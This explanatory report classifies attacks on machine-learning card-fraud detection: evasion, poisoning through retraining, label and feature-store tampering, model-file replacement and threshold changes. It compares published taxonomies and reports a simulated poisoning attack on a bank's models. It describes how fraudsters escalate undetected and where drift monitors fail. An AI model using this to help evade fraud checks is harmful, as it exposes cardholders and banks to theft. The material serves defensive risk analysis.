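# Threats to machine-learning fraud detection in card payments: how attacks on the data pipeline and the model are classified

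## How a card-fraud model is fed, trained and corrected

Card-fraud detection means deciding, for each payment, whether the person using a card has the right to use it. Banks and payment processors (the firms that handle card payments for merchants) leave most of this work to machine-learning models. A model learns from past payments what fraud tends to look like and gives each new payment a fraud score, a number that expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Because fraudsters change their methods and customers change their habits, the firm repeatedly retrains the model on recent payments and fraud reports. An attack on such a system can be a data-pipeline threat, which enters through the payments, datasets, labels or features that feed the model, or a model threat, which deceives, alters, copies or extracts information from the trained model.

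Card issuers, merchants and processors lost $33.41 billion to fraud worldwide in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a release from the Nilson Report, the trade publication that compiles the figure. That was 1.2% less than in 2023, and equal to 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume. The United States had about 26% of the volume and almost 42% of the losses. Researchers, including Zeng, Bi and colleagues in *FraudBench* (2026), often cite the total and do so correctly, but outsiders can do little to check it because the Nilson Report reserves the full data for subscribers (*Card Fraud Losses Worldwide*, 2025). The next worldwide count is due in December 2026, according to the publication's *Editorial Calendar 2026*.

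### From the card terminal to a decision

When a customer pays by card in a shop, the terminal encrypts the details and sends them to a payment gateway, which passes them to the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank sends an authorisation request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, called the issuing bank, which approves or declines the payment. *Fraud Detection in Banking*, Aghabozorgi and Lin's guide to building fraud detection systems on Google Cloud, describes this route and adds that the gateway, both banks and the network can all run fraud checks. One payment may therefore pass through several fraud models that belong to different firms.

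The request carries little information. In the guide's example, it contains identifiers for the transaction, the terminal and the merchant, the time, the type of transaction, the amount and currency, the card details and a few reference numbers. An online purchase can add information about the device and the network connection. A person with a stolen card controls little beyond where and when they shop, how much they spend and which device they use. Zeng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their benchmark, which tests fraud and credit-risk models against attack. Their attacker can influence the transaction fields and what customers report about themselves, but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records, the platform's internal risk scores or an account's history.

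The next step is ingestion. The system receives the request, stores it in a database for later use in training, and starts computing features, which are the model's inputs. Some features are fields of the request. The more informative ones compare the payment with the card's earlier payments, because an amount or merchant that is unusual for one customer is routine for another. Aggregated features, such as a card's average payment amount over 30 days, are computed from several past payments.

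Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) show how much these features add in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, which uses more than 30 million real card payments. They computed 13 aggregated features (sums, means and counts over the previous 24 hours, restricted for instance to payments in the same country or merchant category) and gave them to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure between 0 and 1 that rewards catching frauds without many false alarms, rose from 0.163 to 0.219. Both values are low and come from an older generation of experiments, but in 2026 Zeng and colleagues still treat tree-based models as a common choice in production.

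Aggregated features are hard for a thief to manipulate. Suppose a card made 45 payments in the past 30 days, totaling $1,350. The average is $30, so a new payment of $300 is ten times the average. The thief can add payments but cannot change the 45 already made. Doubling the average would take 34 more payments of $100, which would raise the card's payment count, recorded by another feature, from 45 to 79. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, make the general point that features built on an account's past use limit what an attacker can do.

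The system can calculate some aggregated features nightly, but it needs others, such as the number of payments in the last ten minutes, within milliseconds. Both kinds go into the feature store, the database that computes, keeps and serves model inputs. It has an offline part for training and an online part for live scoring.

The model turns these inputs into a fraud score. A separate service then decides what happens to the payment. Almeida calls this service the decision layer in a post on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank. In the simplest case, the decision layer compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the payment goes through. If it is above, the firm declines the payment or sends it to a human investigator.

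Descriptions differ on how much of this happens before a payment is authorised. Aghabozorgi and Lin place the feature lookup and the model in the live path. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* lists five layers of control. Only the first two, terminal checks and blocking rules, run before authorisation. Scoring rules and the learned model follow in near real time and can block the card, and investigators come last. Nguyen and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, in which a real-time check has about a hundred milliseconds. It therefore usually relies on simple rules and on models that use only raw fields, and it tends to let doubtful payments pass. A slower system checks the payments afterwards using aggregated features. Where the stronger model runs only after authorisation, the first fraudulent payment can succeed whatever score that model gives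 it, and the firm can only stop later ones.

### Rare frauds and false alarms

The example processor is an invented firm that handles 1 million payments a day, of which 0.2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent. Every week it retrains its model on the last 90 days of payments, which comprise 90 million payments, including 180,000 frauds.

Is 0.2% realistic? It is close to the rate in one much-used public dataset of card payments, where Zeng and colleagues give the share of fraud as 0.17%; in another, of online payments, they give 3.5%. Actual European card traffic is far cleaner. A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted nearly 17 million frauds in about 111 billion payments with cards issued in the European Economic Area, according to 24.hu's *Hétszeresére nőtt a bankkártyás csalások száma Magyarországon négy év alatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That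 is about 0.015%, or one payment in 6,500. At that rate the example processor would have some 14,000 frauds in its window instead of 180,000, and each one would weigh correspondingly more in what the model learns. (The much lower 0.002% in the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) is a share of the value of all payments, bank transfers included.)

At any of these rates, accuracy is a poor guide. A model that approved every payment at the example processor would be right 99.8% of the time but catch no fraud. Recall and false positives are more informative. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model catches, and a false positive is a legitimate payment that it treats as fraud. The table shows both for one day at two thresholds, using detection and error rates that are also invented.

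| One day at the example processor | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Frauds missed | 500 | 200 |
| Recall | 75% | 90% |
| Legitimate payments | 998,000 | 998,000 |
| False positives | 4,990 (0.5%) | 19,960 (2%) |
| All payments above the threshold | 6,490 | 21,760 |
| Frauds among them | 23% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches 300 more frauds but inconveniences almost 15,000 more honest customers. Even at the higher threshold, roughly three of every four alarms are false, because legitimate payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. Approving every payment would be 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.5% at the higher threshold and 98.0% at the lower one.

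The rarity of fraud also limits what people can check. If the example processor's investigators can review 1,000 payments a day, they see 0.1% of the traffic and less than a sixth of the alarms at the higher threshold. If they picked from those alarms at random, they would confirm about 230 of the day's 2,000 frauds. They would confirm more by starting with the highest scores, but most frauds would still have to be discovered in some other way.

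### Where the labels come from

The model needs past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate to learn from. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, distinguish two sources of these labels. Investigators quickly supply a few, for the alarms they had time to assess. Labels for nearly all other payments arrive later and depend on customers.

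A customer who finds an unfamiliar charge disputes it, which can lead to a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment that the cardholder or the issuing bank disputes. The cardholder's bank reclaims the money from the merchant, according to 24.hu. People also dispute payments for goods that never came or did not work, so the firm has to pick out the fraud-related chargebacks before using them as labels. Errors and abuse can occur at this step.

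If nobody disputes a payment, the firm eventually assumes it was legitimate and labels it accordingly. The great majority of payments get their label this way, without anyone ever reviewing them. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that cardholders often don't read their statements, so some frauds stay permanently mislabelled as legitimate in the data.

Label delay is the time between a payment and when its true label is known. Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar interval in a working fraud-detection system, from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of that card. Of the affected cards, 1% were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks after they happened.

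How quickly customers notice card fraud depends largely on how they find out. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) reports a survey in which 37 of the 53 victims who learned of the fraud through a notification had noticed it within an hour, compared with 29 of the 75 who found it on a statement. The researchers suspect that the second figure is too high, since some respondents probably counted from the moment they opened the statement. The sample is small and the answers rely on memory, but more victims had found the fraud on a statement than through a notification, which fits a delay of days rather than minutes.

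*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment firms commonly observe payments for 120 days or more before they trust the labels used to evaluate a fraud model. Solozobov is an independent researcher and offers no survey of firms to support this figure, so it is better read as a practitioner's rule of thumb than as a measurement. With a 120-day wait, no payment in the example processor's 90-day training window would have a settled label. A firm that wants a model fitted to this month's fraud therefore has to train on incomplete labels. Even if every label settled after ten days, the newest ten days of the window would hold 10 million payments and 20,000 frauds, and some of those frauds would enter training as legitimate payments.

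*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a compromise that keeps the two kinds of label apart by using two classifiers. One learns from investigators' feedback on recent alarms, the other from the delayed labels, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes to the fraud score. The first classifier reacts faster to new kinds of fraud, but it cannot learn from fraud that the existing system fails to flag.

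### Retraining and release

At the end of the week, the example processor assembles a new training set. Each row holds one payment's features and its label, and the features must be the values at the time of payment. If the firm used today's 30-day average for a payment from last month, the average would include later purchases, perhaps the rest of the thief's spending, and the model would learn to rely on information it won't have when it scores live payments. Aghabozorgi and Lin name this lookup of past values as one of the main uses of a feature store.

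The firm then trains the new model, tests it, enters it in a registry of approved models and puts it into service. Large processors commonly run the new model alongside the current one for a while before switching over, according to Solozobov, and regulated institutions add manual checks. These precautions add a deployment delay to the label delay, so it takes longer to put a model that can detect a new kind of fraud into service.

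Each weekly retraining at the example processor replaces about 7 million of the 90 million payments in the training window, or 8%. A payment stays in the window for 90 days, so it helps train 12 or 13 successive models. A mislabelled payment also helps train each new model with the wrong label until somebody corrects it.

Almeida regards frequent retraining as the only lasting defence. He argues that attackers will find weaknesses anyway, and that a firm that tries to close each one with a handwritten rule ends up with a brittle system. In his view, the firm does better to allow exploits within limits and use them as training data. This argument is persuasive for fraud that somebody notices, but it depends on the exploits being labelled correctly and on the attacker not influencing the training data.

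Until the labels arrive, the firm has to watch for problems in other ways. Almeida suggests monitoring the decisions themselves, with an alarm that goes off when the rate of declined card purchases over six hours falls more than 20% below the rate of the week before. This would catch a sudden, large exploit, as intended, but miss a gradual one. If the example processor declines all 6,490 payments above its higher threshold, and a fraudster gets another 100 a day past the model, the number of declines drops by about 1.5%.

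Solozobov tested a different approach, which compares the distributions of features and scores over time. He introduced artificial changes into about 590,000 online payments from the public IEEE-CIS dataset and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every change that altered the features, but it detected nothing when the link between features and fraud changed and the features kept their usual distribution. The changes were artificial, so the successes are limited evidence of how the monitor would perform on live traffic. The failure does not depend on the artificial set-up, because without labels no method can detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers are trying to cause such a change.

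### What attackers want and what they know

Security researchers sort attacks by the property of the system that they damage. An integrity attack makes the model score a fraudulent payment as legitimate, while the rest of the traffic flows as usual. An availability attack makes the system unusable, for instance by blocking so many honest customers with false alarms that the firm has to switch the model off. A confidentiality attack reveals secrets, such as details of the people in the training data or how the model works. Lunghi and colleagues, who apply this scheme to fraud detection, use the term "inference attacks" for attempts to extract the training data.

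They also grade attackers by their knowledge of the target system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the model's numerical weights. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the type of model without its weights, or a portion of the training data. A black-box attacker knows nothing at the start and can only make payments and see which ones succeed. Every trial needs a card. Lunghi and colleagues describe fraudsters who test the model with a batch of compromised cards and lose some of them to blocks, so the supply of stolen cards limits how much they can find out.

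## How taxonomies classify attacks on fraud models

A taxonomy can sort attacks on a fraud model along at least six axes: the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the access the attack requires, its entry point, the stage of the model's life cycle at which it happens, and the learning mechanism it exploits. Most published schemes combine several of these. Researchers broadly agree on how the attacks work, and when their schemes conflict, it is usually because they combine the axes differently.

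### What each axis can separate

Classifying attacks by entry point is the most practical approach for a bank, because someone is responsible for each entry point. Anyone who holds a card can submit payments, while only certain employees and programs can write to the feature store. However, quite different attacks can start at the same point. A fraudster's purchase may be intended to get past the current model, or to mislead the next one by becoming part of its training data.

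Firms regularly retrain card-fraud models, so attacks on them are harder to sort by lifecycle stage than attacks on a model that a firm trains only once. A payment that the example processor scores on Tuesday joins the training set at the end of the week, so it belongs to both the scoring and training stages. Anyone who sorts by stage has to decide whether to classify an attack by when the attacker acts or by when the damage begins.

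Under the attacker's goal, Lunghi and colleagues also distinguish targeted attacks, which push the model towards one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, for which any wrong answer will do. This matters in image recognition, where a model may choose among a thousand classes. A fraud model usually has two, so there is only one wrong answer for a fraudulent payment and the distinction nearly disappears. (The word "targeted" also has another use, for poisoning that affects only certain payments.)

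Researchers who classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge draw the boundaries between categories in different places. In a 2020 study of banking fraud by Carminati and colleagues, which Lunghi and colleagues summarise, the black-box attacker knows the card's earlier transactions and holds a dataset similar to the bank's. The grey-box attacker also knows the model's features. A "black-box" success rate from that study therefore applies to an attacker who knows more than the term suggests.

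An attacker's access is distinct from their knowledge, though the two are easily confused. A data scientist who has left the bank may know every feature in the model but be unable to write to anything. A clerk in the disputes department can change labels without knowing how the model works. Access also includes what the attacker can see. Lunghi and colleagues' table of evasion methods shows which need the model's numerical output and which need only its decision. A thief at a checkout sees whether a payment is approved but not its fraud score, so they would need a leak or an insider to use a method that depends on the score.

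Researchers are most interested in classifying attacks by learning mechanism, since this helps them match algorithmic defences to attacks. This classification is less useful to the people monitoring payments, because the bank sees the same disguised payment whether the fraudster arrived at it by calculation or by trial and error.

### Data-pipeline threats and model threats

The broadest division is between threats to the data pipeline and threats to the model. Data-pipeline threats cause errors through the data the model learns from or receives, whereas model threats can arise even when that data is accurate.

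| Branch | Attack | Entry point | Access needed | Property violated | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Poisoning through ordinary payments | Live payments | Cards or merchant accounts | Integrity or availability | After retraining on those payments |
| Data pipeline | Tampering with stored training data | Training database or a supplier's dataset | Write access | Integrity or availability | After the next retraining |
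| Data pipeline | Compromise of labels | Disputes, investigators' verdicts or the labelling tool | Ability to file disputes, or write access | Integrity or availability | After the next retraining |
| Data pipeline | Intrusion into the feature store | Online or offline part | Read or write access | Any of the three | Reading: at once. Online changes: at the next affected payment. Offline changes: after retraining |
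| Model | Evasion | A live payment | A usable card | Integrity | At once |
| Model | Copying the model, or extracting information, through use | The system's responses | Many payments, or access to fraud scores | Confidentiality | Once the attacker has enough responses |
| Model | Theft of the model file | Model registry or server | Read access | Confidentiality | At once |
| Model | Alteration or replacement of the model | Model registry, server or supplier | Write access | Integrity or availability | When the live system loads the altered model |

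Evasion is hard to classify. The fraudulent payment enters through the payment stream, so classifying by entry point alone would make it a data-pipeline threat. It counts as a model threat because it doesn't require false data in the pipeline. The system records the merchant, amount and time correctly, but the model misjudges the payment. Payments that an attacker makes so that the model will learn from them are also recorded accurately, but they take effect through the training set, by changing the model that later makes the error.

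Evasion and pipeline tampering can give the model identical inputs. Suppose a thief makes several small purchases so that a later, larger one looks normal. This changes the card's aggregated features, but it is evasion because every value in the feature store is still true. An intruder who typed the same values into the store would be tampering with the pipeline. The main reason to distinguish the two is that the bank would need a better model against the thief and tighter permissions against the intruder.

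The attacks also differ in when they take effect and how long they last. At the example processor, a false value in the online feature store can affect the very next payment on that card, and it remains until the system recomputes it. A planted payment has no effect until the weekly retraining, but then stays in the training window for the rest of its 90 days. A replaced model file takes effect as soon as the system loads it, but the next weekly release overwrites it, so the attacker would have to repeat the swap to keep it in place.

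### General schemes

The AI Exchange is a continually revised guide from OWASP, an open community known for its guides to software security. Its *0. AI Security Overview* divides threats into three groups. Development-time threats arise while a firm gathers data and trains or obtains a model. Input threats arise through use of the model, when someone gives it inputs and observes the outputs. The third group covers threats to the running system that do not go through ordinary use, such as a break-in to the server that holds the model. The overview also names three attacker goals, to disclose, deceive or disrupt, which correspond to attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

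The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* lists five threats: evasion, prompt injection, extraction of sensitive data, copying the model through its answers, and exhausting the system's resources. All except prompt injection can apply to a fraud model that reads only amounts, times and merchant codes. Prompt injection does not apply because it means planting instructions for a language model.

The OWASP AI Exchange lists data poisoning under *3. Development-time threats* and divides it by effect. Sabotage makes the model err on regular inputs, while targeted poisoning, also called a "backdoor", makes it err only on specific ones. The Exchange's example of targeted poisoning is a model that has learned to ignore fraud at one particular amount.

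The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), separates predictive systems, which include fraud models, from generative ones. Its main classes of attack on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Within poisoning, it distinguishes targeted attacks, which make the model err on particular chosen inputs, from backdoor attacks, which depend on a trigger. Against a bank, a targeted attack could get one planned purchase accepted, while a backdoor attack could get any payment with a secret pattern accepted. A search for triggers could find the pattern but would miss the targeted attack.

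Cross-references between the schemes do not remove such differences. For data poisoning as a whole, the OWASP AI Exchange refers readers to NIST's section on targeted poisoning, which does not cover sabotage. The remaining work on its 2026 roadmap includes closing gaps and mapping the guide to NIST and MITRE ATLAS.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its basic unit is a step in an attack. The OWASP AI Exchange links its single entry on data poisoning to two ATLAS techniques, one for poisoning training data and another for publishing poisoned datasets, and links supply-chain management to a third. Dividing attacks into steps helps an investigator reconstruct an incident in order, but it makes ATLAS a poor basis for counting attacks, since one campaign normally involves several entries.

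Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) covered both intentional failures, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones, which happen without one. Security taxonomies have since mostly dropped the unintentional half, and the OWASP AI Exchange explicitly treats accidental false data as outside the scope of security. That limit is reasonable for a security guide but awkward for a fraud team. A fraud that a cardholder overlooked and a fraud that a bribed clerk marked as legitimate leave the same wrong label in the training set, and the team will often find the error before it knows the cause.

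### Schemes written for finance

Lunghi and colleagues focus on card fraud specifically. They start with threat modelling, which means describing possible attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities before choosing defences. Their taxonomy is a tree that first separates attackers who want information from attackers who want to influence the system. It then divides influence into attacks on availability and attacks on integrity. Integrity attacks are either poisoning, where the attacker can inject or modify training data, or evasion, where the attacker has no access to the training set.

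The tree is easy to remember, but it lists poisoning only as a branch of integrity. An attacker could also poison a model to cause mass false alarms, which would be an attack on availability. Similarly, the summary matrix in the OWASP AI Exchange lists data poisoning only under the integrity of the model's behaviour, even though a saboteur may intend to disrupt the service.

In a later book chapter, three of the four researchers, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026), again use threat modelling to build a taxonomy of attacks and apply it to card fraud. They observe that researchers have used images to study most attacks and have largely ignored card-fraud detection, so it remains unclear how well those attacks carry over to security applications. The financial taxonomies therefore need careful reading, since a demonstration on images can be the reason a category is included.

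The most detailed financial scheme comes from Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey that covers trading, lending and identity checks as well as fraud. (It is a separate work from the FraudBench benchmark.) They sort attacks by lifecycle phase and then by mechanism, and arrive at 17 subtypes, numbered S1 to S17:

- Training and updating covers three subtypes of data poisoning (changes to labels, to features, or through added examples) and three of model poisoning.
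- Deployment and inference covers four ways of disguising an input so that the model misjudges it.
- Operation and monitoring covers four subtypes of prompt injection and three of deepfakes, which are synthetic faces or other media used to defeat identity checks.

Seven of the 17 subtypes apply directly to card-fraud scoring: the data-poisoning subtypes S1 to S3 and the disguised inputs S7 to S10. The model-poisoning subtypes S4 to S6 mostly concern federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of customer data, so they matter to a bank that belongs to such a consortium. The remaining seven attack language models and identity checks. They could help a criminal open an account or mislead an investigator's software assistant, but they do not alter the fraud score.

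Even among the seven relevant subtypes, the research seldom concerns card payments. Zeng and colleagues cite card-fraud studies under S7, S9 and S10, and work on sequences of bank transactions and on share prices under S8. Their table lists an S1 study as "fraud detection", and only the text makes clear that its financial data were insurance claims. The evidence for S2 comes from gas prices, images and text, and the evidence for S3 comes from photographs, artificial data points and a system that recommends cloud services. Zeng and colleagues state that several of these methods transfer to finance, but an argument by analogy is weaker than a test on payments, particularly when the original data have no aggregated features and no label delay.

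The four subtypes of disguised input also overlap. S7 is defined by what the attacker changes, S8 and S9 by how the attacker calculates the change (in one step or by repeated optimisation), and S10 by the model on which the attacker calculates it. A single attack can be described in all three ways. Zeng and colleagues discuss an attack on company accounts under S7, although it uses projected gradient descent, their standard example of S9. They put a card-fraud study under S10, although it used the one-step method that defines S8. S8 and S10 are hard to separate for attacks on tree-based fraud models. The one-step method needs a gradient, which measures how a small change in each input would move the output, and a random forest does not provide one. The attacker has to calculate the change on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the forest.

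Some attacks have no subtype. Zeng and colleagues limit their survey to algorithmic attacks on the integrity, availability or trustworthiness of decisions, and consider privacy only where it affects these properties. They therefore list copying a fraud model as preparation for S10 and have no subtype for extracting its training data. They also exclude studies of conventional security that have no learning component. This exclusion is sensible for a survey of machine-learning research, which would otherwise have to cover every kind of attack on a bank.

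The drawback is that intrusions fit the subtypes poorly. If somebody breaks into the labelling tool and marks frauds as legitimate, the result falls under S1. If the intruder changes stored features before training, it falls under S2. Zeng and colleagues list access to data-engineering outputs as a precondition for S2 in their comparison of poisoning subtypes. But the subtypes leave out the break-in itself and the defences that would stop it, such as permissions, logs and a second person's approval. A bank that worked only from the subtypes could concentrate on statistical checks of the labels and fail to change the labelling tool's password.

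### Three attacks, several places

A good taxonomy has a place for every relevant attack, and ideally only one. It sorts all categories at the same level by the same principle, and its categories lead to different defences, since a distinction that doesn't affect the defence is mostly a burden. These aims can conflict, because finer categories help with choosing a defence but overlap more. Three attacks on the example processor show how well the schemes work: a fraudster makes payments so that the model will learn from them, an intruder alters a feature value just before scoring, and an intruder replaces the model file.

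| Attack | Two-branch division | Lunghi and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made to be learned from | Data-pipeline threat | Poisoning | S3, in the training phase | Data poisoning, a development-time threat |
| Feature value altered just before scoring | Data-pipeline threat | Evasion, by default | S7 by its effect; the break-in is out of scope | Two possible runtime entries; no specific row in the summary matrix |
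| Replaced model file | Model threat | No clear place | No place | Three entries, depending on where the swap happens |

Payments that a fraudster makes so that the model will learn from them are the easiest to classify. Everybody calls this poisoning, and it fits the MITRE ATLAS technique for poisoning training data. It is harder to assign the attack to a phase of the system's life, because the fraudster acts while the system is in operation and has no access to the training set. The firm itself copies the payments there. The OWASP AI Exchange includes this route, with the example of fake accounts that post favourable reviews so that a system recommends a product, but files it under development-time threats. Zeng and colleagues have a phase whose full name includes "feedback", but it contains only prompt injection and deepfakes, so an attack through retraining belongs in their training phase.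 In a bank that assigns the phases to different teams, the people who monitor live payments could conclude that poisoning is not their responsibility, and the people who train the model may never look at how individual cards behave.

The altered feature value is harder to classify. The trained model is intact but receives a misleading input, as in evasion. The tree of Lunghi and colleagues also classifies this attack as evasion, because the intruder influences the model without touching its training data. That classification is mathematically defensible but unhelpful in practice, because a thief with a stolen card can choose the amount of a purchase but cannot rewrite the card's 30-day average. A robustness test that allowed changes only to the fields a cardholder controls would not cover this attack.

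The most suitable description is in the OWASP AI Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, which covers conventional break-ins with consequences specific to AI. Its introduction mentions hacking a database of "augmentation data", meaning data that the system adds to the model's input. A feature store fits this well, but the detailed entry defines augmentation data as context added to a prompt, and a fraud model has no prompt. Another entry on the same page covers interference with the model's input or output logic, which also fits if the intruder changes the value on its way from the store to the model. The summary matrix in the OWASP AI Exchange's overview has no row for manipulated augmentation data, so a reader using the matrix would find only the catch-all row for generic runtime threats. If the firm later saves the false value and trains on it, the intruder has also poisoned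 the next model, perhaps unintentionally, so the attack can also be classified as poisoning.

The schemes define model poisoning differently, and not all of their definitions cover replacing a model file. Zeng and colleagues use the term for harmful updates that a participant submits during training, but swapping a file requires no such update. The catalogue entry *model poisoning*, from a draft by the security-certification body HITRUST, uses it for altering or replacing a trained model's file, which can happen at various points in development or in the running system. NIST also applies the term to direct changes to a trained model.

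The OWASP AI Exchange classifies a replaced model file by where the swap takes place. A swap in the firm's development environment is direct development-time model poisoning, while a model that a supplier delivers already manipulated is supply-chain model poisoning. A change to the parameters of the live system is listed separately under runtime threats. A researcher doesn't need this much subdivision, but it is useful to a bank because a different team or firm guards each place. A literal reading of the tree of Lunghi and colleagues would, oddly, make the replaced file a case of evasion, because the intruder wants fraud to pass and has not touched the training set.

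### Using a scheme as a checklist

For a checklist, gaps do more harm than overlaps. A bank that finds the same attack under S8 and S10 only has to review it twice. But a bank could work through all 17 subtypes of Zeng and colleagues, including deepfake faces and seven kinds of poisoned or disguised data, without being prompted to check who can replace the file in the model registry. Zeng and colleagues wrote their survey to map research and do not offer it as an audit list. Overlaps matter more when banks count attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that an attack in several steps can involve several threats, as when a criminal steals a model, experiments on the copy and then sends disguised inputs to the real system. An incident register could record that as one attack or as two, so totals from banks that follow different rules are not comparable.

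A bank and its supplier may use the same term for different attacks. If a supplier says it has "controls against model poisoning", the bank should ask whether they address harmful updates from consortium members or tampering with a model file on a server. Software that screens members' updates does not protect the stored file. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends access controls, checksums and encryption for the file, but these would not stop a dishonest member from submitting harmful updates.

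The entries a bank can act on also depend on who owns the model. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes firms that use a hosted model, firms that run a model obtained elsewhere and firms that train their own, and it advises recording responsibilities separately for each component. A bank that buys fraud scores from a card network cannot inspect the network's training labels, but it can ask how the network protects them. The bank still has to secure its own thresholds and the fraud reports it sends back to the network.

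They also suggest a first step that does not depend on any taxonomy, which is drawing the flow of data through the system, listing what each stage produces or stores, and giving each item an owner. For the example processor, the list would contain the payment records, the labels, both parts of the feature store, the training set, the model file and the threshold. The threshold is easy to forget, but an intruder who raised it could let thousands of fraudulent payments through without altering any payment, label, feature or model weight. None of the 17 subtypes covers this attack. It would probably come under interference with the model's output logic in the OWASP guide, but a bank is more likely to notice the threshold on its own list of what somebody could change.

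## Poisoning through ordinary payments

A fraudster can influence the next version of a fraud model without the access to the bank's systems that editing stored records or changing labels would require. When the current model misses a fraudulent payment, the bank stores it as legitimate, and the next version is trained on it with that label. If enough such payments build up, the new model gives similar frauds lower scores. The fraudster can then spend more, and those payments go into the following training set too.

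The same payment is therefore evasion when it is made and possibly poisoning afterwards. *AdvBench*, Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis at Politecnico di Milano, says that a successful evasion automatically poisons the model if the bank retrains it periodically. The mislabelled payment does enter the training data automatically, at least until somebody corrects its label, but it is much harder to establish whether it changes any later decision.

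Some poisoning is unplanned, because frauds that nobody has reported by the next retraining enter the training set as legitimate payments. A deliberate poisoner adds to this mislabelled data and has to add enough payments, or choose them well enough, to affect the model.

### The simulated attack on an Italian bank

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment, which used online transfers from an Italian bank, not card payments. One dataset held about 588,000 transfers from December 2012 to September 2013, and the other about 476,000 from October 2014 to February 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but nearly all the frauds were generated artificially to imitate two common schemes: stolen login details, and malware that redirects a customer's own transfer. In the later dataset, at most 627 of some 4,800 frauds were real.

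The researchers trained six fraud models on the later dataset and gave a simulated attacker a surrogate model. For each of thirty victims, the attacker studied past transfers, drafted a fraudulent one with a plausible time and amount, and tested it on the surrogate. If the surrogate rejected it, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again, giving up once the amount was too small to be worth stealing. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten drafts.

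Draft transfers that passed went to the bank's model. If the model flagged one, the bank froze the victim's account and the attacker could no longer use it. Otherwise the transfer entered the training data as legitimate, and the attacker waited for the bank to retrain, then tried larger sums. Each simulation covered two months, with the bank retraining every week or every two weeks.

The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge. In the white-box case, the surrogate was an exact copy of the bank's model. The grey-box attacker knew the model's features and retraining schedule, but not the algorithm or the training data. The black-box attacker knew none of this, but the term again understates the attacker's access. This attacker still held some of each victim's past transfers, could watch new ones arrive, and trained the surrogate on the earlier dataset from the same bank. Paladini and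 colleagues acknowledge that such data are hard to get and that they did not test a surrogate trained on differently distributed data.

They also tested three attack strategies. A greedy attacker made fewer transfers and raised the amounts quickly, a conservative one made more and raised them slowly, and a medium one fell in between. The table gives the average sum stolen from all thirty victims across the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. It also shows each model's false positive rate, the share of legitimate transfers it flagged in a test without an attacker.

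| Model | False positive rate | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with a second, unsupervised model | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees built in sequence) | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
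| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

Individual thefts ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000 for attackers with limited knowledge, and the largest white-box theft was €1,029,231. Knowing the features and the schedule did not consistently help the attacker. Against XGBoost and the support vector machine, the grey-box attacker stole less on average than the black-box attacker.

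When the attacker had limited knowledge, the bank's model eventually flagged a transfer for between 53% and 91% of the victims. In the best of these results, a random forest protected 91% of the victims, but the attacker still stole €65,107 because the protection often came after the first successful thefts. In the white-box case, the models could not detect any of the fraud, because the attacker had an exact copy of the model and sent only transfers that the copy accepted.

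Paladini and colleagues suggest that attackers can steal money more easily when the detection model is simpler. Another possible explanation is the difference in false positive rates. In the black-box column, the higher a model's false positive rate, the less money was lost. A model that flags more transactions overall will also flag more of the attacker's transfers, so the random forests may seem more robust partly because their thresholds are lower. Six models are too few to settle this, and a fair comparison would first have set them all to the same false positive rate.

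Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, supports the second explanation. Ventura's support vector machine flagged 17.7% of legitimate transfers. In most settings it was the hardest of eight models to steal money past, which Ventura attributes to its many false alarms. In the experiment by Paladini and colleagues, the same kind of model had the fewest false alarms and the largest losses.

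None of the six models would be usable at a large card processor without changes. At their false positive rates, the example processor would raise between 44,000 and 93,000 false alarms a day, compared with 4,990 at its higher threshold. A firm that needs fewer false alarms has to raise its threshold, which would let more of the attacker's payments through, so in this respect the experiment probably understates the danger.

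### How much of the theft was poisoning?

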